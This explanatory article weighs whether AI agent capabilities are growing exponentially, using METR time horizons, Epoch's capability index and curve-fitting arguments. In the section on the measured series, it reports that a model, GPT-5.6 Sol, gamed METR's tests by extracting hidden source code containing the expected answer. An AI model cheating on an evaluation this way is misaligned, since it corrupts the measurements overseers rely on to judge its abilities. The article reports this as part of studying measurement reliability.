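# Is progress in autonomous systems exponential? How to judge a trend from two years of capability jumps

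## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person steering each step. The term covers driverless cars, robots and software agents, which are programs built around an AI model that can write and run code, use other software and correct their own mistakes. Such systems improved quickly between 2024 and 2026, and many researchers, investors and journalists call the improvement exponential, meaning that some measured quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Whether they are right matters a lot, because a quantity that doubles every four months is eight times as large after one year and 512 times as large after three.

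Much of the public argument centers on a single chart. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit with about 30 staff, tests how long a software task AI models can complete. The chart plots the results against the models' release dates, and it climbs steeply. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares the chart to Moore's law, the observation that the density of components on a computer chip kept doubling at a regular pace. The article also describes investors and AI researchers studying the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off.

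Do two years of rapid gains justify expecting the same growth factor in the years ahead? People who answer yes often run four claims together:

1. The measured quantity grew exponentially.
2. It will go on growing at that rate.
3. The measure tracks ability in general, beyond the kind of task in the test.
4. The ability is ready for use, so that someone can hand over real work and rely on the result.

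Each of these needs its own evidence. For example, a humanoid robot's sprint times could fall exponentially for years without the robot getting better at loading a dishwasher.

A forecast that extends past growth into the future can be too high or too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast that Cotra, who writes that she now works at METR, made on 14 January 2026. The best model at the time could complete software tasks of about five hours half the time, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24, with 15 and 40 as her 20th and 80th percentiles. A model released in February was then measured at about 12 hours, and by 5 March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. One forecast and one noisy measurement hardly prove that people who follow the trend usually guess low, but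 a forecast that assumes a steady rate can also fail because growth speeds up.

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which limits what they can show about general ability. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that they differ systematically from real work because a program can score all of them automatically, no other agents take part, and few involve a scarce resource or penalize mistakes. METR concedes most of this. It has also measured other fields and found similar exponential trends there, at very different absolute levels. This is decent evidence that the speed of progress carries over to some other work, but not that the level does. Models seem weaker at judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked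 models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff found none of the designs useful.

Readiness for real work depends on reliability, which, as Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a graph of 50% success leaves out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents at the company completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. By comparison, a model released in February had already reached 50% success on METR tasks of about 12 hours. The comparison is rough, since the models and the tasks differ, and OpenAI's researchers may have changed what they hand over as the agents improved. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from gaps of this kind that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do at work. Still, the agents' estimated success rate on real tasks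 at OpenAI doubled in seven months, which is rapid progress by most standards.

### Four shapes of growth

In conversation, "exponential" often just means "fast", so the table compares exponential growth with three alternatives. Every quantity starts at 1. The linear one gains 1 each period, and the exponential one doubles. In superexponential growth, the doubling time gets shorter. The superexponential quantity in the table doubles in the first period, and its growth factor then rises by 10% each period (2, 2.2, 2.42 and so on). The S-curve, also called a logistic curve or sigmoid, comes close to doubling at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, which is 100 here.

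| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Superexponential | 1 | 2 | 4.4 | 10.6 | 28.3 | 267 | 3,692 |
| S-curve | 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 13.9 | 39.3 | 72.1 |

At period 3 the exponential quantity is 8 and the S-curve is 7.5, a difference that a modest measurement error would hide. By period 8 they are 256 and 72.

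On an ordinary scale, equal distances up the axis represent equal amounts added. Linear growth is a straight line. Exponential and superexponential growth both curve upwards and are hard to tell apart by eye, while the S-curve bends upwards and then levels off. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth is a straight line on this scale, superexponential growth bends upwards, and linear growth keeps getting flatter. The S-curve runs nearly straight for a while and then flattens out below its ceiling. Its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, is at half the ceiling (between periods 6 and 7 in the table). By then, its slope on the logarithmic scale has already fallen to half its value near the start.

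The formula for exponential growth is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d)

where x₀ is the starting value, t the time elapsed and d the doubling time, the period in which the quantity doubles. After one doubling time the exponent is 1 and the quantity has doubled; after three it has grown eightfold. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the formula into log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/d, a straight line with slope 1/d. One consequence matters for everything METR measures: if every value is too high by the same factor, say three, the whole line moves up but its slope stays put, and so does the doubling time. A measure can be badly off about the level and still right about the rate.

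### How METR arrives at a 50% time horizon

The 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and METR still follows the paper's basic procedure.

METR first pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks against the clock. The easiest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, with a thirtyfold gain as the target, takes eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. The original study used more than 800 timed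 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work, and researchers estimated times for tasks that had no usable human time. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same issues. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that takes two hours for a skilled professional who is new to the project.

METR then runs the AI model on the same tasks inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools and memory and limits its attempts. The model typically tries each task six to eight times, and each run counts as a success or a failure. Reviewers check for runs that passed by cheating.

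Now METR has, for one model, a success rate on each task and a human time for each task. It fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length. Written out, the predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task. The fitting procedure picks the two numbers h and β that best match the observed successes and failures, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. (This curve has the same S shape as the growth curve above, flipped, but it describes one model at one date. It has no bearing on whether progress over the years follows an S-curve.)

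The last step is to find the 50% point. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Suppose a model has an h of 60 minutes and a β of 1. Its predicted success is 80% on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve predicts 80% success. Because h and β determine the entire curve, the 80% horizon is not a fully independent measurement, as METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on the measure's limits.

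METR estimates the trend by plotting the horizons against release dates on a logarithmic scale and fitting a straight line. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to early 2025. The doubling time is shorter if the line starts in 2024.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects two common misreadings of the horizon. The first is that it measures how long an agent can work alone. In fact, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The second is that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

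### The measured series since the start of 2024

The table begins with the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which shows roughly where things stood at the start of 2024. Rows marked "before" come from METR's January 2026 update, which preceded its March 2026 correction. The rounded values for o1 and GPT-5.2 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, which the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote after the correction (Lee, 2026). He gives 40 minutes for o1 and puts GPT-5.2 at half the value for Claude Opus 4.6.

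| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106) | Nov 2023 | 3.6 min | 1.6–7.5 min | before |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 min | 3–10 min | before |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | about 40 min | | after |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 1 h | 32 min–1 h 46 min | before |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min | before |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h | before |
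| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min | before |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | about 6 h | | after |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 11 h 59 min | about 5–66 h | after |
| Claude Mythos Preview | added to chart May 2026 | at least 16 h | | after; beyond what the tasks can measure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR report June 2026 | 11.3 to over 270 h | | after; no reliable value |

The correction changed how METR's software fits its curves. The software had been penalising steep curves, which made all of them slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a curve that is too shallow reaches the 50% mark at too long a task length. METR found that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the later "before" rows are somewhat high: Lee's April figure for GPT-5 is three hours.

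The tasks themselves raise larger doubts. Finding a 50% point takes some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and the suite behind these figures is running out of tasks that models can't do. It has 228 tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of them take 16 hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer. With so few long tasks, a handful can change the result a great deal. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the value for Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

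GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate is unreliable for a different reason, cheating. METR (2026) detected more of it in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how one treats the runs with cheating, and METR does not endorse any of these values. Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore the last model in the table with a usable point estimate, though the upper end of its interval is about 13 times the lower end.

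Even allowing for all this, the horizon has grown. From GPT-4 in November 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 it rose from 3.6 to 320 minutes, a factor of 89, or about six and a half doublings in just over two years. Solving the formula for d gives a doubling time of a little under four months. With the least favourable pair of values, the top of the GPT-4 interval and the bottom of the Opus 4.5 interval, the factor is still about 23. We can't tell from two end points what shape the path between them had, only that the rise was large.

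The rate also seems more reliable than the levels. Kwa and colleagues note that errors in the horizons are highly correlated between models, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all of them together. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. This is a forum post by a pseudonymous analyst, and AI wrote almost all of the code. It also doesn't test whether METR's stronger professionals took the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time as well.

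METR has since moved on from this suite. In September 2026, it based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest in training a small language model quickly (METR, 2026). On 20 November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with a new time-horizon plot that includes far longer tasks and more open-ended work. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities continue on an exponential path. The plot's values don't simply extend the table above, because new tasks can change old results. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for the November 2023 GPT-4 fell by 57%.

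The other measure often cited in this debate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each AI model. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates it by combining results from many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI puts frontier progress since late 2024 at 14 points a year, according to the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

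## How the choice of measure changes the shape of progress

The ECI has been rising in a straight line, by fourteen points a year. Epoch AI dates that trend from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Over the same period METR's time horizons doubled every few months, so progress looks exponential to someone who follows only that measure.

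The table shows four models on both scales. The capability values come from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind the ECI. Epoch AI later rescaled these values to give the index more convenient numbers. The horizons are METR's figures from before its March 2026 correction.

| Model | Capability | Gain | 50% time horizon | Gain | Horizon predicted from capability |
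|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | | 5 min | | 7 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 0.45 | 60 min | 55 min | 37 min |
| o3 | 2.51 | 0.29 | 121 min | 61 min | 108 min |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 0.14 | 214 min | 93 min | 181 min |

Across the four models, each gain in capability is smaller than the last and each gain in minutes is larger, so progress seems to be slowing down in one column and speeding up in the other. These gains aren't rates, though, because the releases are nine, two and four months apart.

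### One picture with two vertical axes

The last column uses a conversion that Ho and colleagues fitted:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

where C is the capability score. They fitted it on about 60% of the models that had both numbers and used the rest as a check, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). The formula turns sums into products, since adding a fixed amount to C multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. The best models gained about 0.55 units of C a year. That multiplies the horizon by 7.6, which is a doubling roughly every four months. Epoch AI gives a similar rule of thumb for the rescaled index: when it launched the ECI, five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon. At 14 points a year, that comes to 2.8 doublings.

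The two measures agree this well partly because they rest on nearly the same equation. Ho and colleagues model a benchmark score as

score = σ(α(C − D)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

where D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. METR's curve for the chance of success, 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), can also take the form σ(β(ln h − ln t)). Write C for ln h and D for ln t, and it's the same formula. METR's method therefore treats the logarithm of the horizon as the model's ability. METR then reports h, while Epoch AI reports C. When Epoch AI compares the two measures, it takes the logarithm of the horizons first, which puts them on a roughly linear scale.

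Logarithms are only one way to change a curve's shape. If two quantities both rise without pause over the same period, pairing their values by date gives a rule for converting the first curve into the second. The conversion keeps the order of the models and changes only the distances between them. A suitable rule can turn a straight line into an exponential, or an exponential into an S-curve. The claim "AI progress is exponential" therefore needs a measure and a unit before anyone can check it, as in "The 50% time horizon on METR's tasks, in minutes, grew exponentially."

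"Exponential" also describes ratios, so it needs a scale with a true zero, which the ECI lacks. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and could have chosen 1,130 and 1,150 without changing anything about the models. Percentage growth in the ECI is therefore meaningless. A straight line stays straight when the scale is shifted or stretched, so it is meaningful to say that the ECI rises linearly, though this depends on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. Epoch AI thinks ten points should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, but that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. Nothing outside the benchmarks can confirm that the steps are equal.

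The two measures don't match perfectly even after the conversion. Progress on both sped up in 2024, but Epoch AI finds a 90% acceleration in the ECI from April and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons from October. The size and timing of the speedup depend on which tasks went into the test.

### Units that mean something outside the test

The best reply to the rescaling argument is that people can't choose every scale freely. A company counts dollars, and the owner of a driverless car counts the miles between interventions, when a person has to take over. If that distance doubles, someone takes over half as often per mile, however the axis is drawn. When a quantity like this grows by the same factor every year, it is in fact growing exponentially.

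Even so, some choice of measure remains. Suppose a car goes 100 miles between interventions, then 200, 400 and 800. Per thousand miles, that is 10 interventions, then 5, 2.5 and 1.25. The distance grows exponentially, but each doubling avoids half as many interventions as the one before. A company that pays a remote operator for each intervention therefore saves less with each doubling, but the later doublings may matter most to a company that wants to remove the operator.

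Hours of task horizon don't add up the way hours of labor do, even though human task time has a true zero and employers buy work by the hour. METR would not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, since many people could solve them in parallel. A ten-hour horizon therefore describes how long a single connected piece of work can be, not how much work an agent can take over. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, METR adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. An agent might need half as many interventions but fail in more complicated ways, so that each intervention takes a person more time.

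METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and used the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty rises with human time. They found that it rises steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. About three of the six and a half doublings in horizon between the November 2023 GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 fall in that 2-to-30-minute range.

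Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons grew exponentially. But when they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to minutes, and only shifted and stretched the scale, the result was almost identical to METR's chart (R² of 0.996). So the straight line on METR's logarithmic chart may be, in effect, a straight line in test-taking ability with the axis labeled in minutes. This supports the trend, which evidently doesn't depend on the flat stretch, but it weakens forecasts in hours and weeks. Those forecasts assume that the link between ability and human time will keep its present form for tasks longer than any in the suite, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that.

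### Did METR's choice of tasks produce the exponential?

In the forum post *How to game the METR plot*, a critic objected that METR's account of success falling steadily with the logarithm of task length fits well only for tasks under a minute. The critic also wondered how much the horizons depend on the logistic curve. A METR staff member, speaking in a personal capacity, fitted a different curve as a quick check and still got an exponential trend. The staff member explained that METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly in the logarithm of their length, and that models' raw scores on them rise roughly linearly over time.

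A test might have 20 tasks that take one to two minutes, 20 that take two to four, 20 that take four to eight, and so on. If a model solves 20 more tasks every four months, always the next longest ones, its score rises by the same number of points each time, but its horizon doubles.

The spacing of METR's tasks determines the shape of the raw score, but it did not build the exponential into the test. Suppose METR had instead spaced the tasks evenly in minutes, with one task for every minute up to 16 hours. A model that solves every task up to its horizon and none beyond it would score 0.4% with a horizon of four minutes, 6% with one hour and 31% with five hours. The raw score would then rise faster and faster, but the horizons would be the same. So the roughly steady rate of doubling is a finding about the models, at least on this kind of task.

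### Percentages and log-odds

A percentage score can't go above 100, so every rising benchmark score must eventually flatten, and one that rose slowly at first will form an S-curve. Faulty questions can lower the real ceiling. Models reach the ceiling on most benchmarks within a few years or even months, which is why Ho and colleagues combined many benchmarks. A score that levels off at 95% is weak evidence that the models have stopped improving.

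Converting a success rate, p, to log-odds removes the ceiling at 100%. The odds of success are the number of successes per failure, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, here to base 10.

| Success rate | Odds | Log-odds | Failures per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 500 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.95 | 100 |
| 99% | 99 | 2.00 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 3.00 | 1 |

An increase in success rate from 90% to 99% is ten times as large in percentage points as one from 99% to 99.9%, but the two are almost equal in log-odds, and each cuts failures by a factor of ten. If the log-odds rise in a straight line over time, the success rate follows an S-curve, and near the top the failure rate falls exponentially. One person can then truthfully report that a system has plateaued while another reports that it is improving exponentially. Which description is more useful depends on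 how serious a failure is. Going from 99% to 99.9% hardly matters for a system that writes first drafts of emails, but for one that drives a car it matters more than all the earlier gains.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, provide a real case. They took thousands of text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalog of occupations and collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI answers from people with experience in the relevant job. An answer counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models went from about 60% to 70% success on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Mertens and colleagues express this progress in three ways:

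- The success rate rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.
- The failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years.
- The length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months.

The last figure looks far more dramatic than the others because the success curve is so flat. In these data, the success rate is only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that take ten times as long, so a small rise in success at every length greatly increases the task length at which the curve crosses 60%. The doubling time depends on the ratio of how fast success improves to how steeply it falls with length. When Mertens and colleagues reanalyzed METR's data, they found a slope four times as steep. With that slope, the same improvement in their own data would have produced a doubling time of about 11 months. They prefer to track the success rate because, on an almost flat curve,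 progress too small to notice would double the horizon very quickly.

This is a serious objection to using human task time as a universal measure. It works only where long tasks are much harder for AI than short ones. METR's software tasks mostly meet that condition, but a lot of office work apparently doesn't. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 if the log-odds keep rising at the same pace, a scenario they describe as fast. Measured in percentage points, progress would appear to slow towards the end of that period.

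### METR's comparison across domains

In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), Kwa and Cheng extended the measure beyond METR's own tasks. They ran almost no new tests and instead chose nine benchmarks that had published scores for many leading models and some way to estimate how long the tasks take people.

METR's usual method needs a result for every model on every task, and most benchmarks publish less. Where scores existed for parts of a benchmark, such as its easy, medium and hard questions, Kwa and Cheng fitted both the horizon and the slope to those scores. Where only an overall score existed, they used the average slope from METR's own suite, on which each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and found the horizon that would produce the published score. They also corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. When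 they tested the cruder method on METR's own suite, the resulting horizons were always within a factor of two of the originals and usually within 25%.

| Domain | Data | Source of the human times | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | METR's suite, LiveCodeBench, SWE-bench Verified | timed attempts; Kwa's own practice times; annotators' estimates | 2–6 months |
| Mathematics | MATH, mock AIME contest | Kwa's attempts at 28 problems; the exam's time limit | 2–6 months (AIME about 3) |
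| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | experts' estimates | 2–6 months |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | length of demonstrations; recorded sessions | similar to software |
| Self-driving | Tesla Full Self-Driving | distance and assumed speed | about 20 months |

In software, mathematics and science questions, the horizons were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes. In computer use, where an agent navigates websites and desktop programs, they were 40 to 100 times shorter. If the software horizon is 100 minutes, the computer-use horizon is one to two and a half minutes. Kwa and Cheng put computer use about two years behind. They found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

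The self-driving estimate instead starts from the average distance between interventions in Tesla's driver-assistance software, as recorded by FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with data from two apps. Kwa and Cheng converted miles to minutes, assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways and weighting the two equally. If failures come at a constant rate and k is the average time between them, the chance of driving for a time t without one is e^(−t/k). This reaches one half at t = k · ln 2, so a car that averages 100 minutes between interventions has a 50% horizon of 69 minutes. They found about 0.6 doublings a year, which is annual growth of roughly 50%, compared with 700% for a four-month doubling time.

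This is the only series in the comparison based on real-world use, and it is also the slowest. Its slowness is easy to overinterpret, because drivers may turn the software on only where they expect it to work well, which would distort the average, and because Kwa and Cheng think that Waymo, a rival that doesn't publish the necessary data, is probably far ahead of Tesla. Still, both growth rates are exponential, so knowing that a trend is exponential is of little use without knowing its doubling time.

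The method did not work for some tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating to 50% would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but only because a video's length has little to do with how hard the question is. Measuring tasks in dollars failed in a similar way. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with real prices, OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. A "dollar horizon" would therefore be meaningless, although a model's total earnings are still a good measure. For robots, Kwa and Cheng describe how they would take human times from the demonstrations for 18 tasks in RLBench, a benchmark of robot manipulation, but they state no horizon or growth rate in their written results.

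They warn that each result is noisy. Many of the human completion times are guesses, some horizons lie outside the range of task lengths in the benchmark, and leaderboards often lack the best models. OSWorld's horizon is especially uncertain. Selection may also bias the results, because people tend to build benchmarks for skills that they expect AI to acquire soon. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) relays an extreme example from his colleague Tamay Besiroglu, in which a similar analysis based on chess would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. The chess calculation is speculative, but it shows that a long horizon in one field is weak evidence of a long horizon in another.

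Later work has confirmed the fast pace in software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that horizons on METR's enlarged suite have doubled every 131 days since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161 days). However, test conditions strongly affect the measured pace. *Think Fast* (2026) tested models that had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, and found exponential growth with doubling times of 246 to 387 days, depending on the type of question.

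The gap in computer use has had less attention. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (November 2026) still relies on METR's 2025 figure of 40 to 100 times. For physical work, METR's January 2026 note gives a single number, a horizon of about two minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at making coffee in the real world. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that robotics may need a different measure, since the time a person takes may be a poor guide to how hard a task is for a robot.

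## What two years of data can show about the shape of a curve

From late 2023 to late 2025, METR's 50% time horizon grew by a factor of about 89, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as it would under exponential growth. The early part of an S-curve would look much the same. Because the two curves stay very close for a long time, telling them apart requires measurements more precise than the small gap between them.

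### Why an early S-curve passes for an exponential

The usual formula for an S-curve is

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, t₀ the date of the inflection point and k the growth rate at the very start. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the 1 hardly matters and y is almost equal to

E = L · e^(k(t − t₀))

This is the matching exponential, the path growth would have taken without a ceiling. Dividing the first formula by the second gives y/E = 1/(1 + e^(k(t − t₀))), which equals 1 − y/L. The S-curve is therefore below its exponential by the fraction y/L, the share of the ceiling it has reached. Its growth rate falls by the same fraction, from k to k(1 − y/L). The table shows this for a quantity that initially doubles every four months.

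| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall against the exponential | Doubling time at the current pace | Time left until the inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.0 months | 27 months |
| 10% | 10% | 4.4 months | 13 months |
| 25% | 25% | 5.3 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 50% | 8 months | none |

Suppose the horizon followed an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours. When it reached 10 hours, the matching exponential would be at 11.1 hours, and the inflection point would be only about a year away. That gap is much smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which METR says is often a factor of two in either direction. An S-curve doesn't fall to half of its matching exponential until the inflection point, so a single horizon estimate of typical precision can't reveal the ceiling before then.

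A series of measurements is more reliable than a single one because errors shared by all the models don't change the shape of the curve, but some errors mainly affect the newest models and do distort it. The longest tasks in METR's suite probably take less time than listed, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. When METR tried to correct for this in March 2026, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, while models before Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed. If the horizon doubles every four months, Opus 4.6's drop equals about two and a half months of progress. METR considers the correction very uncertain and can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

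The fitted success curve also makes horizon estimates less reliable. In another check, METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell by a quarter, to nine hours, because a model that never fails easy tasks gets a steeper curve, which drops to 50% success at a shorter task length. Since better performance can lower the estimate this much, the horizon is a poor way to detect a 10% shortfall.

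Estimating the ceiling is harder still. Since the shortfall equals y/L, the ceiling is the current value divided by the shortfall. With a horizon of 10 hours, a shortfall of 20% implies a ceiling of 50 hours, 10% implies 100 hours, and 2% implies 500 hours. METR gives this sensitivity as one reason for not fitting an S-curve to its data, because small changes in the early points produce "wildly different asymptotes". Its other reason is that it has seen no sign of a slowdown, which is decent evidence against a ceiling close to the present values but very weak evidence against one ten times higher.

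### The starting date changes the forecast

Even fitting a straight line requires choosing where it starts. METR's January 2026 update gives doubling times for three starting dates, on both its original tasks and the enlarged suite. The last column shows the trend on the enlarged suite extended for two years.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Growth in two years |
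|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 13 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 48 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 300 times |

(METR did not retest the oldest models, so the 2019 trend on the enlarged suite borrows their earlier values.)

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. Two years of growth at these rates would give the best models horizons of 70, 255 or 1,600 hours. In 40-hour weeks, that is under two weeks, just over six weeks or 40 weeks. All three forecasts come from the same organization and largely the same data, and each is a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

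With the original tasks, the trend since 2024 would give about 100-fold growth over two years instead of 300-fold. METR's 95% interval for the 131-day doubling time corresponds to 23-fold to 113-fold growth over the same period. METR published no interval for the trend since 2024, which is based on the fewest models.

If the horizon had followed a single exponential since 2019, changing the starting date would change the estimated doubling time only through noise. The doubling time gets shorter with each later start, which suggests that growth sped up, as Kwa and colleagues already suspected in their original paper. Part of the speedup may come from METR's tasks. A line that starts in 2024 begins in the 2-to-30-minute range, where Nguyen and Fithian found that doublings came easily. But this can't explain all of the speedup, because the horizon still doubled every 3.7 months between Claude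 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, both well past that range.

It helps to choose the start of a trend for a reason that doesn't depend on how the chart looks. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, repeat a warning that people who choose the segments of a trend after seeing it can tell any story they like. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an economic model of AI research, uses the trend since 2023 because that is roughly the period in which researchers have used frontier AI in their work. This is a sensible reason for a model of AI research, but it doesn't show which rate will hold next.

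### The S-curve of February 2026

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as exponential growth. METR's original paper had mentioned an S-curve as an alternative, with an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, which would mean progress had been slowing for eight months when their paper appeared.

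The curve's ceiling isn't stated in words, but it must be roughly 200 minutes, about twice METR's values for the best models around June 2025 (94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4).

Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation, in the form of a second model with two parts:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

"Base" is the ability a model gets from its initial training on large amounts of data, and "reasoning" is what it gains from further training to work through problems step by step. Both depend on the release date, and the reasoning term is zero for models without that further training. The fit determines the constants γ₁ and γ₂. The formula multiplies the two terms because reasoning training helps a weak base model little but makes a strong one much better.

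When each part follows its own S-curve, the fit puts the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. The first date is about two months after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. On this account, base models improved exponentially until further scaling became too expensive, and reasoning took over before the slowdown became visible. Extending a straight line on METR's chart therefore assumes that new breakthroughs will keep arriving in time.

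They support this with a theorem about a simplified case, in which several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied together. The product keeps rising until the last inflection point and then levels off. But the theorem fits METR's chart less well than it seems to. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, and every S-curve's growth rate falls from the start. So the product can only get flatter on a logarithmic scale, but METR's series got steeper around 2024. The fitted model can get steeper because its reasoning term switches on partway through.

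The table shows how closely each curve matched the horizons. The last column is the square root of the error, which gives a typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 min |
| Two-part model, S-curves | 204 | 14 min |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 min |
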